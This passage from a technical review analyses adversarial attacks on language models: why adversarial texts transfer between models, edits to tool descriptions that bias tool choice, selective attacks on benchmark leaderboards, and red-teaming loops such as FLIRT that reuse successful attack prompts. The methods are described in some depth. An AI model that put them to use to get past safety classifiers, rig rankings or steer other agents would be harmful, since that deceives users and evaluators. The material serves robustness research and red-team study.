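A small sample adds more uncertainty. If annotators read 40 successes from a much larger batch and find that 15 have changed labels, the estimated share of changed labels is 37.5%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. If the apparent success rate is 80%, the real rate could then be anywhere from 38% to 62%.

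Nobody can apply this correction to Dynamic Deceptor without counts of how many rewrites kept their label. Its success rate on hate speech with GPT-4o was 96.8%. If a third of the successful rewrites were no longer hateful or offensive, the real rate would be about 65%.

### When a softened text still does its job

Sultana and colleagues reply that the right standard of similarity depends on what the sender wants. Their billing notice adds details that were not in the original spam and drops its urgent tone, but it still gets the reader to call the number, which is a real failure for someone running a spam filter. The reply is a good one here, because a message's purpose largely determines whether it is spam, and the rewritten message keeps that purpose. The correct label is therefore unchanged, and the low similarity scores were wrong.

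The same reasoning is weaker for hate speech. If the sender wanted to insult someone and the rewrite contains no insult, the filter has roughly served its purpose by forcing the sender to be civil. But a politely worded message can still demean its target, and then the attack has worked. The attacker's satisfaction isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so annotators should judge whether the rewrite breaks the rule that the filter enforces, without seeing the original.

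The reply also depends on the sender using the same text that passed the filter. Sultana and colleagues suggest that a spammer could put the missing links and phone numbers back by hand. That would make the message useful again, but it would also create a new message, which the filter might recognise as spam because of the restored link or phone number.

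## Why a text that fools one model fools another

An attacker who can't query a spam filter can write messages that fool another model and hope that they also get past the filter. Many texts do transfer in this way, even though a search attack picks its edits by measuring how one model's probabilities change, and a model with different weights would often have given different measurements. In the experiments below, the share of texts that also misled another model ranged from under 10% to 100%, so an explanation has to cover both why texts transfer and why the rate varies so much.

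### What each explanation predicts

Ilyas and colleagues proposed the best-known explanation in 2019, in a study of image classifiers. They argued that some patterns in training data predict the correct label even though a tiny change to the input can reverse them. To test this, they altered pictures until a classifier mistook them for another class, relabelled them with that wrong class and trained a new classifier on the result. The new classifier still did well on ordinary pictures, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

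Film reviews could contain patterns of the same kind. Suppose that negative reviews mention the running time more often than positive ones. A classifier can then gain accuracy by treating any mention of it as a sign of a negative review, and an attacker can add or remove a mention without changing the opinion the reviewer expresses. If this is why attacks transfer, they should transfer between any two models that have learned the same task, even from different reviews, because the pattern holds for film reviews in general.

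A simpler explanation is that the two models learned from the same texts. Every collection has accidental patterns, such as those left by one prolific reviewer who hates musicals, and two models trained on it may learn the same ones. If so, transfer should be high between models with the same training data and lower when the data differ. This prediction is hard to test on large language models because they all learn from much of the same public web.

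Some original texts may also be hard for every model to classify. In one review tested by Xu and colleagues, the reviewer says that a famous sled race lasts for days, while the film only felt as if it did. GPT-3.5 correctly classified the review as negative until PromptAttack added the word "simply". The correct label depends on the joke, so almost any change might cause an error. If some texts are hard for every model, different attacks should succeed on the same ones. Sultana and colleagues found substantial overlap between the texts on which their attacks succeeded, and concluded that some texts are inherently more vulnerable.

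A text may also transfer because the target model is weaker than the one it was written against. A classifier that misclassifies many unusual sentences will also misclassify many adversarial ones, whichever model they were written against. If this explains transfer, texts written against strong models should fool weak models much more easily than the reverse.

Transfer may also depend on how the attack chooses its edits. A search that tries 200 edits on one model and keeps the best will partly select edits that work only because of that model's quirks. A language model that rewrites a whole review without testing the result on a model has less opportunity to exploit such quirks, so fluent rewrites should transfer better than edits chosen by gradient or search.

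Several of these explanations can be true at once. Attacks can also appear to transfer when none of them is true, because the rewrite has changed the text's correct label. If a rewrite turns a negative review into a positive one, every competent model will call it positive, and the attack will seem to transfer perfectly.

### Same training data, different model

In *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023) trained two models on the same data, attacked one and tested the resulting texts on the other. They used TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, another attack that swaps synonyms. The table gives the share of adversarial texts that the other model misclassified.

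| Texts | TextBugger | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 47.2% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| Enron emails (spam or not) | 39.6% | 29.5% | 26.0% |

These figures appear to include texts whose originals the other model had already misclassified, so the true transfer rates may be a little lower. Even without that correction, between 42% and 74% of the texts failed to fool a model trained on exactly the same examples. Shared training data may help a text transfer, but it is far from enough to ensure that it does.

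In another experiment, Shen and colleagues found that small random changes inside a model often stop these texts from fooling it. They attacked a BERT model on Amazon reviews, then gave it the same adversarial texts again while randomly switching off 10% of its internal values. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 93%, but only 56.0% of the TextBugger texts, 46.6% of the TextFooler texts and 59.4% of the PWWS texts still fooled it.

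So slightly disturbing the attacked model undid about half of the successes. A separately trained model was fooled nearly as often as the disturbed original, which suggests that many of the texts that fail to transfer only barely fooled the original model. One reason is that the attack in these experiments stopped as soon as the model gave the wrong label a probability above 0.6, so it did not push texts much further.

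BERT uses numbers called attention weights to set how much each word affects its processing of the others. Shen and colleagues also took edited texts that had fooled BERT and ran them again with the attention weights from the unaltered originals. BERT then classified 87% to 91% of them correctly, depending on the attack. This suggests that the edits worked in large part by changing which words BERT drew on, and another model may already draw on different words.

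### Which words each model relies on

*TF-Attack* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes poor transfer to this difference. BERT-Attack ranks words by their effect on the source model's output. The paper reports that, for the same sentence, a few words had high scores and the rest had low ones with BERT, while all the words had almost equal scores with LLaMA. A ranking from one model can therefore lead the attack to edit words that hardly affect another model's output.

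Researchers ran BERT-Attack on IMDb film reviews against five models: a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM, BERT, LLaMA and Baichuan, a Chinese language model. The attack fooled the model it targeted 86% to 95% of the time. When they gave the altered reviews to the other models and to ChatGPT, the success rates ranged from 8.7% to 27.2%, with an average of about 17%.

TF-Attack tries to make the edits less dependent on the source:

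1. ChatGPT sorts the words of a review into five levels according to how much they affect its overall sentiment. The source model has no part in this.
2. The attack replaces words from the same level together instead of one at a time, and it tries more substitutes for words in the higher levels.
3. It checks the results on the source model but adds random noise to the measured drop in confidence, so that the search doesn't just keep whatever happens to work on that model.
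4. It mixes in typos, extra words, meaningless user names and other edits from PromptAttack's list of nine, in proportions that depend on the length of the text.

The table compares success rates on models other than the source, averaged over all the available sources.

| Target | BERT-Attack | TF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 21% | 60% |
| LSTM | 20% | 52% |
| BERT | 16% | 40% |
| LLaMA | 12% | 41% |
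| Baichuan | 23% | 45% |
| ChatGPT | 14% | 33% |

The average rose from about 17% to about 45%. For four of the five models, success against the source model changed by less than five percentage points, so TF-Attack is not simply a stronger attack overall. The result fits the idea that edits tailored to one model transfer badly.

Research on images has produced similar results. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that randomly resizes and pads the picture at each step. This improved the attack's success on other models more than it reduced its success on the source model. Another image attack was based on the observation that different classifiers rely on different regions of a picture, much as BERT and LLaMA rely on different words.

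But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ChatGPT's ranking, because TF-Attack also added the noise and the extra kinds of edit. A stray user name might distract any model, whichever ranking was used. The amount of editing probably doesn't explain the difference, because when both attacks targeted LLaMA on IMDb, BERT-Attack changed 9.6% of the words and TF-Attack changed 9.9%.

The correct labels of some reviews had probably changed too. Human readers chose the dataset's label for 88% of the original IMDb reviews but only 79% of TF-Attack's successful versions. If readers made mistakes equally often on both, the correct label had changed for about 12% of the altered reviews. That could inflate the transfer figures by several points, but it's too small to explain a gain of 27 points.

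Some models are easier to fool than others, which explains part of the pattern. In the BERT-Attack column, the two older networks did worse than BERT, LLaMA and ChatGPT. Baichuan is an exception, since BERT-Attack's texts misled it more often than they misled the CNN. Similarity between models also seems to matter. Among texts written against other models, those written against LLaMA misled Baichuan most often (27.2%), and those written against Baichuan misled LLaMA most often (16.0%).

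### PromptAttack's texts on other models

PromptAttack doesn't measure word importance or run a search, so its rewordings are unlikely to be tailored to a source model. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5's rewordings on two versions of Llama 2, and on BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, both of which they had trained separately on each task. The table gives attack success rates for the texts that GPT-3.5 wrote with five examples in its prompt.

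| Target | Film reviews | QNLI | Average of all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.23% | 49.00% | 48.34% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 89.75% | 54.54% | 64.91% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 87.26% | 85.35% | 73.84% |
| BERT | 78.42% | 30.11% | 36.89% |
| RoBERTa | 74.85% | 26.91% | 34.26% |

In the opposite direction, texts that Llama 2 7B wrote without examples fooled GPT-3.5 38.15% of the time. The paper also reports an average of 63.20% for Llama 2 7B's texts on the 13B version, but all seven numbers in that column are identical to the results of attacking the 13B version with its own texts. Two different experiments are very unlikely to match to the second decimal place on every task, so someone probably copied the wrong column, and we can't rely on these numbers.

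These figures all come from a looser test than strict transfer, which would require a text that fooled one model to fool another as well. For each new target, Xu and colleagues tried all nine rewordings again and counted a success if any of them worked, even one that had failed to fool the model that wrote it. The 64.91% is the share of cases in which at least one of GPT-3.5's nine rewordings misled Llama 2.

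Using the same prompt without examples, GPT-3.5 fooled itself 42.54% of the time, only about four points more often than Llama 2 7B fooled it. For BERT-Attack, the gap in success rate between the source model and other models was about 70 points. The two attacks differ in many ways, but this is what we'd expect if rewordings made without feedback are less specific to one model.

Xu and colleagues take the figures as evidence that GPT-3.5 is more robust than Llama 2. That supports the idea that weaker models are easier to fool, provided "weaker" doesn't mean "smaller". BERT is much smaller than GPT-3.5, but the same texts misled it less often on average. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because BERT was trained on each specific task, while GPT-3.5 had only a prompt. Adversarially trained versions of BERT and RoBERTa did slightly better still, with average attack success rates of 34.69% and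 33.66%.

Film reviews don't fit this account. Each of the five models, large and small, misclassified at least one reworded version of 75% to 90% of the reviews it had first classified correctly. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, the rates ranged from 27% to 85%. Since such different models all failed so often on the reviews, the most likely cause is the texts themselves, either because the originals were ambiguous or because some rewordings changed the reviewer's verdict.

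### Dynamic Deceptor's texts on other classifiers

Sultana and colleagues came closer to measuring a true transfer rate. They saved the texts with which Dynamic Deceptor had fooled GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B and tested them on classifiers that had not been used in the attack.

| Task | Receiving model | Texts that fooled Llama 3 70B | Texts that fooled GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | General classifier | 81.96% | 86.27% |
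| Second spam collection | General classifier | 98.90% | 99.30% |
| Hate speech | Hate-speech classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | BERT trained on toxic comments | 90.90% | 68.49% |
| False news claims | General classifier | 100% | 72.00% |

The general classifier sorts texts into whatever categories a user names, without task-specific training. For hate speech, one passage in the paper credits the model to the researchers who collected the tweets, while another cites a separate project, so it's unclear which of the two models received the texts.

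These rates are much higher than the 26% to 58% for word edits between models with the same training data. Fluent rewrites may transfer better because they depend less on the quirks of the model they were written to fool. But the rates would also be higher if the receiving models were easier to fool. At least some of them are small, specialised classifiers, and the texts had already fooled GPT-4o or a model with 70 billion parameters. Testing GPT-4o on finished texts that had fooled Llama 3, without letting the attack query GPT-4o, would better separate the two explanations.

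The receiving models recognised 90% of the unaltered spam and 100% of the unaltered toxic comments and false claims. The perfect score on false claims is puzzling, because even an expert couldn't identify every false political claim from its wording and a few details about the speaker. The classifier may have been calling nearly every short political claim false, but Sultana and colleagues tested it only on false claims, so we don't know. If it was, a longer or more careful version of a claim might have changed its answer even without an attack.

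The 100% rate for hate speech and the rates for toxic comments may also include texts that were no longer hostile, which the receiving model correctly classified as harmless.

### Subtracting the effect of ordinary paraphrasing

Suppose 100 rewrites fool model A, and model B classified all the originals correctly. If B gives 60 of the rewrites a different label from the original's, the transfer rate appears to be 60%. To find out how much of that transfer the attack itself causes, a researcher needs to know how often B misclassifies ordinary paraphrases.

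Annotators now read the 100 rewrites and find that 10 have really changed their label. B was right to change its answer on those, so they drop out of both the numerator and the denominator:

transfer rate among valid texts = 50 ÷ 90 ≈ 56%

Next, the attacker model paraphrases the same originals with no instruction to fool anything. These paraphrases should be about as long and as heavily reworded as the adversarial ones, and annotators should check their labels in the same way. If B misclassifies 25% of them, the attack accounts for the rest:

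effect of the attack = 56% − 25% ≈ 31 percentage points

With 90 texts in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points, so the real effect could be from 17 to 45 points. A study with 20 or 30 successful texts could easily miss it.

This control accounts for the possibility that the target model is simply weak, because a model that can't handle rewording will also misclassify the ordinary paraphrases. It accounts less well for the difficulty of the original reviews. The 90 adversarial texts all fooled A, which selects for difficult reviews, while the ordinary paraphrases include easy ones. A stricter comparison would use only the ordinary paraphrases that A misclassified. If B got 45% of those wrong, the deliberate attack would account for only 11 percentage points of B's error rate on the adversarial texts.

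None of the transfer results so far includes either version of the control. Sultana and colleagues tested most of the receiving models on unaltered texts, which rules out the possibility that those models fail on everything, but not that they fail on unfamiliar wording. Adding the control could change the results a lot. When Pfründer and colleagues tried to make invented stories look true, plain paraphrasing succeeded about two thirds as often as the first adversarial attempt. They measured this on the model under attack, but there's no reason to expect a model not queried during the attack to handle paraphrases better.

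The closest thing to this control comes from a different task. Chen, Gao and colleagues (*SEEM*, 2025) attacked language models that choose between external tools by reading the tools' descriptions. The attack edits words and characters in one tool's description so that the model picks that tool more often. The task has no correct label, so these aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, but the researchers tested both transfer and ordinary rewriting. The table shows how often each model chose the tool.

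| Description edited against | Model choosing | Original | Edited | Rewritten by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | 34.9% | 63.9% | 37.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | 34.9% | 54.2% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | 5.2% | 57.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna 7B | 5.2% | 21.9% | 6.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | GPT-3.5 | 37.0% | 31.8% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | 37.0% | 33.5% | 32.2% |

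Plain rewriting had little effect on the two smaller models' rates, while edits from other models raised them by 17 to 52 points. Nearly all of that gain remains after subtracting the effect of rewriting, so in this case the edits did transfer to the smaller models. The comparison is only approximate, because Chen and colleagues didn't do this subtraction themselves and say little about how ChatGPT rewrote the descriptions.

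Edits made for smaller models worked no better on GPT-3.5 than a plain rewrite. GPT-3.5 was also hard to attack directly, since edits made against it raised its rate only from 37% to 46%. Those same edits had a larger effect on Llama 3 8B, even though they weren't made for it. This lopsided transfer would be expected if the smaller models are weaker targets. Yuan and colleagues found similarly lopsided transfer between BERT-family models and older LSTMs.

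### Attacks that spare the other models

Model strength alone does not explain transfer. If it did, an edit that misled a strong model would also mislead weaker ones. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, looked for edits that would lower one model's score on a public test without changing its rivals' scores, which would let someone manipulate a leaderboard.

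The researchers used 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They tested two attacks, BAE, which replaces words with BERT's suggestions, and DeepWordBug, which introduces typos. Both could change the question or the instruction above it, but not the four answers. They ran each attack once in its usual form and once with an extra rule that accepted an edit only if the target answered wrongly and the other models still answered correctly.

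Several published results with the rule compare a score on chemistry questions alone with an earlier score on all 285 questions, so the difference is meaningless. The table therefore gives changes, in percentage points, only for targets with full results for BAE in both forms.

| Target | Usual attack: target | Usual attack: others | With the rule: target | With the rule: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
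| Mistral 7B | −12 | Qwen2 7B −6, Llama 3.1 8B −5 | −13 | Qwen2 7B 0, Llama 3.1 8B +2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | −17 | 3B version −8, 1B version −3 | −10 | 3B version +1, 1B version 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −17 | 1B version −5 | −11 | 1B version +1 |

BAE in its usual form did not take the other models into account, but they still lost between about one-sixth and one-half as many points as the target, so the models shared some weaknesses. Dubrovsky and colleagues write that the gap between the target and other models rarely exceeded five points without the rule, but every gap in their comparison of three models of similar size was larger than five points.

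With the rule, the attack kept about 60% or more of its effect on the target and did no overall harm to the other models. This was possible even among versions of Llama 3.2, which come from the same developer. In another test, Qwen2 7B fell from 74% to 58% while the smaller 1.5B version rose from 58% to 62%, so a weaker model doesn't necessarily fail where a stronger one does.

The experiment shows that private weaknesses are common enough for an attacker to find, but not that most weaknesses are private. The rule discarded any edit that hurt the other models, so their good scores afterwards are a result of that selection. The experiment also doesn't show how a fourth model, not used in the selection, would have done on the same questions. If that model had lost five or six points, as the others did under the usual attack, the edits would spare only the models used in the selection.

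Not all of the weaknesses concern meaning. Some effective edits inserted an out-of-place word such as "altitude" into a technical question, and others changed the prompt's closing "Answer:" to "note". The scoring counted any reply without a valid letter as wrong, so a model that responded to "note" by starting a sentence would have lost the point even if it could otherwise have chosen the correct letter.

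Dubrovsky and colleagues also tried to make whole paraphrases that would mislead only one model. A language model wrote several versions of each question, and the researchers kept those that best misled Qwen2.5 7B without affecting Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5's score fell by 6 points, but Mistral's also fell by 4 and Llama's by 5. After two rounds of training on pairs of better and worse paraphrases, the drops were 9 points for Qwen2.5, 1 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.

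Word edits had been much easier to aim at a single model. The comparison isn't exact, because the paraphrases were ranked by a score that balanced the two goals, while the word edits had to satisfy a strict rule. Still, the difference agrees with the results for TF-Attack and PromptAttack. A search over single words can find a flaw specific to one model, while a rewritten sentence tends to fool several. Narrowing the rewritten sentence's effect took training, which suggests that the difference isn't only due to how the researchers chose the texts.

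## Recycling successful attacks as in-context examples

PromptAttack's example pairs are fixed in advance and need not have fooled any model. An attacker who has already made a few hundred attempts can also use the successful ones as examples. If the attacker model imitates them, its next attempts may succeed more often.

Most tests of this idea come from red teaming, where the attacker model writes questions or instructions from scratch, without having to stay close to an original text or preserve its correct label. An attempt succeeds if a classifier flags the target's output as offensive or unsafe. These success rates therefore can't be compared with those for reworded film reviews, but an attacker could use the same rules to choose examples for either task.

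### Drawing examples from a pool

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, using questions that Gopher also wrote. At first, Gopher's prompt contained no examples, only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone. The researchers collected 500,000 different questions this way, put them to the chatbot and used a classifier to estimate the probability r that each reply was offensive.

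These questions then became the example pool. For each new question, Perez and colleagues drew five from the pool, put them at the top of the list and had Gopher write the next item. They call this stochastic few-shot generation. The draw is random but favours questions that had worked:

chance of drawing a question ∝ exp(r/T)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and T is a setting called the temperature, which was 0.1 in the main test. For a pool of three questions, the first draw would go as follows.

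| Score r | exp(r/0.1) | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,103 | 87.9% |
| 0.7 | 1,097 | 11.9% |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.2% |

Each extra 0.1 in the score multiplies a question's chance by about 2.7. At a temperature of 1, the same three questions would have chances of 42%, 35% and 23%.

The temperature matters even more in a large pool, where failures far outnumber successes. If 4% of the questions score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, successes would make up only about 9% of the examples drawn at a temperature of 1, but more than 99% at 0.1.

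### More success, less variety

Perez and colleagues compared this method with zero-shot writing, which uses no examples, and with models they had trained further. They trained one model on the zero-shot questions that had worked and three others by reinforcement learning, which rewarded questions that drew offensive replies and penalized drifting from the starting model. The strength of the penalty varied among the three. The table also includes questions that people were paid to write to provoke chatbots.

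| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Trained on successes | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

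Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of each question overlaps with other questions from the same source, so a higher score means less variety. The in-context examples doubled the success rate and raised Self-BLEU by only two points. Training on the successful questions raised the success rate by one more point but reduced variety much more. The question-writing model with the weakest penalty provoked the chatbot most often, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

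Part of the gain from examples came from questions that were offensive themselves, but the harmless questions also became more effective. The shares that Perez and colleagues report imply that about 5.6% of the harmless questions written with examples drew an offensive reply, up from 3.2% of those written zero-shot.

A further test used a smaller version of Gopher, with 7 billion parameters, as the writer and varied the temperature.

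| Examples | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 4.8% | 32.5 |
| Temperature 1 | 5.4% | 6.8% | 33.1 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 9.8% | 16.0% | 33.0 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 11.4% | 24.2% | 32.8 |
| Temperature 0.001 | 13.4% | 36.1% | 33.7 |

Unlike the PromptAttack tests, this comparison separates the effect of having examples from the effect of choosing them well. At a temperature of 1, the sampling is only slightly biased towards high-scoring questions, so most of the five examples were ordinary questions, and they added about one point. Favouring the highest-scoring questions added another eight points.

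The extra success came with less variety in the questions, as the share that were offensive rose from about 5% to 36%. Self-BLEU barely changed because it measures shared wording, so it didn't capture this similarity.

Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated the experiment with much smaller models, using GPT-2 to write questions for the chatbot BlenderBot. The examples raised the rate of offensive replies from 1.7% to 14.7%, and Self-BLEU rose from 37.0 to 39.5. The gains were similar on two other chatbots. Here, too, the questions lost more variety than the small change in Self-BLEU suggests, because the same crude words kept turning up. After GPT-2 was trained on these questions and then with reinforcement learning, it drew offensive replies 69% of the time, but 83% of its questions contained one particular word.

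### FLIRT's short list

In stochastic few-shot generation, the pool of examples stays fixed, so a new successful attack never becomes an example. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses new successes as examples. Its main target was Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, and the attacker model was GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters. The attacker's prompt contained an instruction and four initial examples written by people.

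In each round, the attacker model writes one description, the target makes a picture from it, and two classifiers score the picture. If either classifier flags the picture as unsafe, the description counts as a success and becomes a candidate for the list of examples. FLIRT has four rules for updating the list.

Suppose the list holds examples A, B, C and D, in that order, with scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6, and a new successful attack, N, scores 0.75.

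| Rule | What it does | New list |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | Drops the oldest example and adds N at the end | B, C, D, N |
| Last in, first out | Replaces the latest example | A, B, C, N |
| Scoring | Replaces the lowest-scoring example if N scores higher | A, N, C, D |
| Scoring with last in, first out | Replaces the latest example if N scores higher | A, B, C, N |

The results differ more as successes accumulate. Under first in, first out, four successes replace all the human-written examples. Under last in, first out, the next success replaces N, while A, B and C stay for the whole run. Under the scoring rule, a later success with a score of 0.55 does not enter the list, because the lowest score there is now D's 0.6. The combined rule would also leave it out, but it forces a replacement if the list goes unchanged for several rounds.

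The scoring rule can also take variety into account. It compares the current list with the four lists that it could make by putting N in place of one example, and keeps whichever has the highest total:

score of a list = λ₁ × (sum of the examples' scores) + λ₂ × (sum of 1 − similarity over all pairs)

The similarity is the cosine between the two examples' sentence vectors, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much success and variety count. Suppose N is nearly a copy of A, with a similarity of 0.9, while every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. Replacing B with N raises the sum of scores by 0.35 but lowers the variety term by 0.7. With λ₁ = 1, the rule makes the swap only if λ₂ is below 0.5. Otherwise it keeps the old list and discards N, even though N was a successful attack.

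Neither term depends on the order of the examples, though the order may affect how the attacker model responds. The rule also changes only one example at a time, so it can miss a better list that requires two swaps at once. Methods for optimising a whole set are meant to avoid this limit.

### The comparison with the 2022 method

Mehrabi and colleagues ran each rule for 1,000 rounds from three sets of starting examples. They attacked plain Stable Diffusion and four versions with increasingly strong protection against unsafe pictures. The scoring rule here considered only success, not variety. The table gives averages over the three runs for the plain version and the most strongly protected one.

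| Rule | Plain: success | Plain: unique prompts | Protected: success | Protected: unique prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 54.2% | 40.3% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Last in, first out | 63.1% | 94.2% | 33.3% | 97.2% |
| Scoring | 85.2% | 57.1% | 41.0% | 88.8% |
| Scoring with last in, first out | 69.7% | 97.3% | 34.6% | 96.8% |
| Stochastic few-shot (2022) | 33.6% | 97.8% | 14.1% | 98.0% |

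All four rules beat the 2022 method by a wide margin, but that method was at a disadvantage. Its pool held 1,000 prompts instead of 500,000, so it had far fewer successes to draw on. Mehrabi and colleagues also appear to have generated the pool from the instruction alone, without the four examples people wrote for FLIRT.

On the plain version, the combined rule found more distinct successful prompts than the scoring rule despite its lower success rate, if "unique" means different from one another. The scoring rule succeeded in 852 of 1,000 rounds but wrote only 571 different prompts, so at most 571 different prompts worked. The combined rule succeeded in 697 rounds and wrote 973 different prompts. Even if its 303 failures were all different, at least 670 different prompts worked. The combined rule is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a varied set of test cases.

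### Changing the starting examples, the writer and the judge

The starting examples had a large effect, though the loop can improve on poor ones. With the same instruction, the scoring rule succeeded 93.2% of the time when the examples were detailed and 79.3% when they were less detailed. In another test, it succeeded more than 40% of the time when none of the four starting examples worked on the target, and more than 90% when two of them did.

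FLIRT also worked with BLOOM and Falcon as attacker models, and with Stable Diffusion's own safety filter on. When Mehrabi and colleagues rewarded prompts that did not sound offensive, the share of toxic prompts against the plain version fell from 82.7% to 6.7%, and the success rate from 93.2% to 53.6%. But against the most weakly protected version, the success rate rose from 84.7% to 98.2%. These tests used only one set of starting examples, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Across the three sets in the main comparison, the standard deviation for last in, first out on the plain version was nearly 27 points.

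To test whether classifier errors mattered, the researchers flipped some of the classifiers' verdicts at random. With 20% flipped, the scoring rule's success rate was 77.6%. The reported rates probably include the flipped verdicts, since the 2022 method seemed to improve as the noise increased. In that case, flipping alone would turn a true rate of 93% into about 76%, so the noise barely affected the loop's actual performance. Consistent errors are harder to handle than random ones. If a classifier always mistakes a certain harmless picture for an unsafe one, the loop can learn to request that picture repeatedly, and each request will be wrongly counted as a success.

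FLIRT's advantage also held for text. With GPT-Neo as both attacker and target, the scoring rule drew toxic replies 50.9% of the time and the combined rule 52.4%, compared with 9.9% for the 2022 method. The paper defines the score for this test as the toxicity of the attacker's prompt, not of the reply, so the scoring may have favoured openly hostile questions.

The only transfer test tried successful prompts across the five versions of Stable Diffusion. Of the prompts that worked on the plain version, 93.8% also worked on the most weakly protected one and 54.7% on the most strongly protected. All five versions share the same underlying image generator, so these rates provide little evidence about how well prompts transfer to a separately trained model. If the loop kept repeating a few prompts, the rates may also be based on fewer distinct prompts than they seem to be.

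### FLIRT in later use

Amazon's technical report on its Nova models (2025) describes an adapted version of FLIRT as part of the company's safety testing. Human evaluators supply the starting prompts, a dedicated language model writes new ones, and those that draw a prohibited response go into the next round. Amazon uses the loop in several languages, in longer conversations and with images as well as text. It also uses the loop to look for false refusals, where a model turns down a harmless request. The report doesn't give success rates for the loop or explain how it selects among the successes.

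FLIRT has succeeded less often against newer targets. In *FERRET*, Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026) ran FLIRT against Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, and its attacks succeeded 12.8%, 9.8% and 12.1% of the time, respectively. The judge, the attacker model and the prohibited topics had all changed since 2023, so the drop doesn't reflect improvements in the targets alone. Of the three methods *FERRET* compared, FLIRT wrote the most varied attacks and had the lowest success rate.

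FERRET continues each opening prompt into a conversation, and it succeeded 21.7% of the time against Maverick. When limited to one message, as in FLIRT, it succeeded 13.7% of the time, so most of its lead came from the longer conversations. FERRET also records failed attacks and can show them to the attacker model alongside successful ones, with an instruction to write something more like the successes and less like the failures.

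### Borrowing examples from other questions

An attacker starting on a new topic has no successful attacks on that topic to reuse as examples. Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, tested whether examples from other topics would work. They attacked programs that rank documents by relevance to a search query. GPT-4o wrote misleading articles on medical questions, and an article succeeded if it ranked above accurate ones.

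The prompt contained up to three human-written misleading documents, taken either from the same medical question or from unrelated ones. Human assessors had judged these documents credible but wrong. Unlike FLIRT, the attack didn't feed its own successes back into the examples. A comparison method gave GPT-4o only the question and the false position to argue for.

Examples hardly affected the ranking. Articles written with examples from other questions outranked about 93% of the accurate documents on average, and articles written without examples did about as well or slightly better. The source of the examples did affect what GPT-4o wrote. On the 27 questions from 2021, 98.7% of the articles written with examples from the same question argued for the intended false position, compared with 85.2% of those written with examples from other questions. But a detector did not flag 94.3% of the articles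 written with examples from other questions as adversarial, compared with 85.6% for examples from the same question and 83.4% for no examples.

Bigdeli and colleagues conclude that examples from other questions give the best balance, but their figures for the 2021 questions don't clearly support this. A misleading article has to keep its false position and also escape the detector. Between 84.3% and 85.6% of articles did both with examples from the same question, compared with between 79.5% and 85.2% with examples from other questions. At best, the better evasion made up for the articles that didn't keep their false position. GPT-4o wrote the articles and also judged their position and detectability, so human readers might have reached different figures.

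More examples helped up to about five, after which the ranking results levelled off.

### How a loop narrows

Recycling creates a feedback loop in which the attacker model imitates its examples and the successful imitations become the next examples. Suppose the model can disguise a negative film review with irony, which works 60% of the time, or with technical jargon, which works 30% of the time. The list of examples starts with equal numbers of each, and the model writes each kind in proportion to its share of the list. The first round then produces two successes with irony for every one with jargon. If each new list matches the ratio of the previous round's successes, that ratio rises to four to one in the second round and eight to one in the third.

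A list of four examples is too short to represent a ratio of eight to one. Examples of jargon soon disappear from the list, leaving the attacker model none to imitate, even though jargon would still work on 30% of reviews. A tester who relied on the loop would conclude that the classifier's only weakness was irony.

This can happen even when both kinds work equally well. Under first in, first out, a few chance successes in a row with irony can replace all the jargon examples in the list. That may be why this rule produced so few unique prompts even though it doesn't favour high scores. Last in, first out keeps three of its starting examples, which continue to steer the attacker model back toward them. The 2022 method draws from a fixed pool, so early chance successes don't affect later draws.

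In the most extreme FLIRT test, BLOOM attacked the most weakly protected version of Stable Diffusion. The scoring rule succeeded 86.6% of the time, but only 3.9% of the prompts were unique. The attacker model also matters. When Falcon wrote the prompts and the target was the plain version, the same rule succeeded 82.2% of the time and 98.1% of the prompts were unique. However, counting unique prompts can overstate variety, because two prompts that differ by one word both count as unique.

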